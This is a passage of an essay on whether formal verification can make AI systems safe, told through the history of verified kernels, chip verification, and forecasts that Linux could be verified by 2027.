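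The software around models has better prospects. AI companies are rich, their models' parameters are valuable, and they run the software on their own machines. They don't need to persuade millions of customers to change operating systems or write drivers for thousands of devices, the two things that kept seL4 off ordinary computers. A few companies also serve a large share of users, so a single decision could bring a verified component into very wide use. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that the incentives are too weak for industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals, and proposes a fellowship to train people to verify such software with AI.

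Tegmark would create demand by law. In the same talk, he argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. But drug regulators accept statistics from trials, so the comparison supports a weaker requirement than proof. Careful testing could satisfy a law modelled on drug regulation, and AI companies would have little reason to pay for anything more expensive. A law requiring proofs would run into the same deadlock as verified kernels, since authorities hesitate to require a technology before it is mature.

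### How long anyone can wait

Developers released operating systems without proofs, which was tolerable for decades because they could fix most faults later. AI companies have also released their models without proofs. If the worst AI accidents resemble security breaches, a proof that arrives ten years late will still prevent later ones. But many people who want proofs believe that a single accident could be beyond repair, and a proof that arrived after it would be useless.

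Some forecasters expect verified software to become common soon. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to move formal verification from the fringe into mainstream software engineering. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went much further, forecasting that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips would be verified by 2027.

Compilers are the easiest part of Irving's forecast, since CompCert has existed for years and a validator can check the output of other compilers. Chip designers already prove parts of their designs, such as the circuits for division, but rely on simulation to check the whole chip. Linux is the hardest part. It has roughly 40 million lines of code, about 6,000 times as many as xv6, the small kernel that two MIT researchers verified with Claude Code in 102 days. If human guidance grew in proportion to code size, Linux would need more than 3,000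 person-years. Agents will probably need less guidance per line, and any one computer uses only a small part of Linux, but that still leaves a lot of work to finish by 2027.

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project in which Galois and the company Math, Inc. are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux. This code carries out the handshake that WireGuard uses to open a private connection. They aim to prove that the code is memory safe and follows its protocol, in far less time than people would need without AI. Success would be impressive, but the verified code would make up only about 0.003% of the kernel.

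Whether Linux could be verified by 2027 also depends on what "verified" means. Nobody has a full specification of Linux, so a proof of functional correctness by then is very unlikely. A proof that its most exposed parts are free of memory errors is much more plausible because it needs hardly any specification. Either proof would be strong evidence that proofs about the software around AI need not come late, but it would not show that a model running on that software behaves well.

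### Weaknesses of the analogy

The comparison leaves out teams that failed without publicizing it, so the record probably makes verification look easier than it was. But using kernels as the main example makes verification look slower to arrive than it was. Chip makers took up formal verification of arithmetic much sooner, after a 1994 division bug forced Intel to replace Pentium processors. They had a small design to check, an exact specification to check it against, and a very expensive mistake to avoid. Their case fits the third premise, but not a general rule that proofs take decades.

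A larger difference is that no earlier project had AI that could write proofs. Weak tools and scarce labour account for most of the 36-year delay before seL4, so past delays are weaker evidence of future ones, at least for code. The prediction that verified AI safety would be confined to niches is much less affected, because verified software was confined to niches for other reasons as well.

The analogy may even be too optimistic for the behaviour of models. None of the earlier teams had to wait for a specification that nobody knew how to write, so their dates can't be used to estimate how long such a wait would last.
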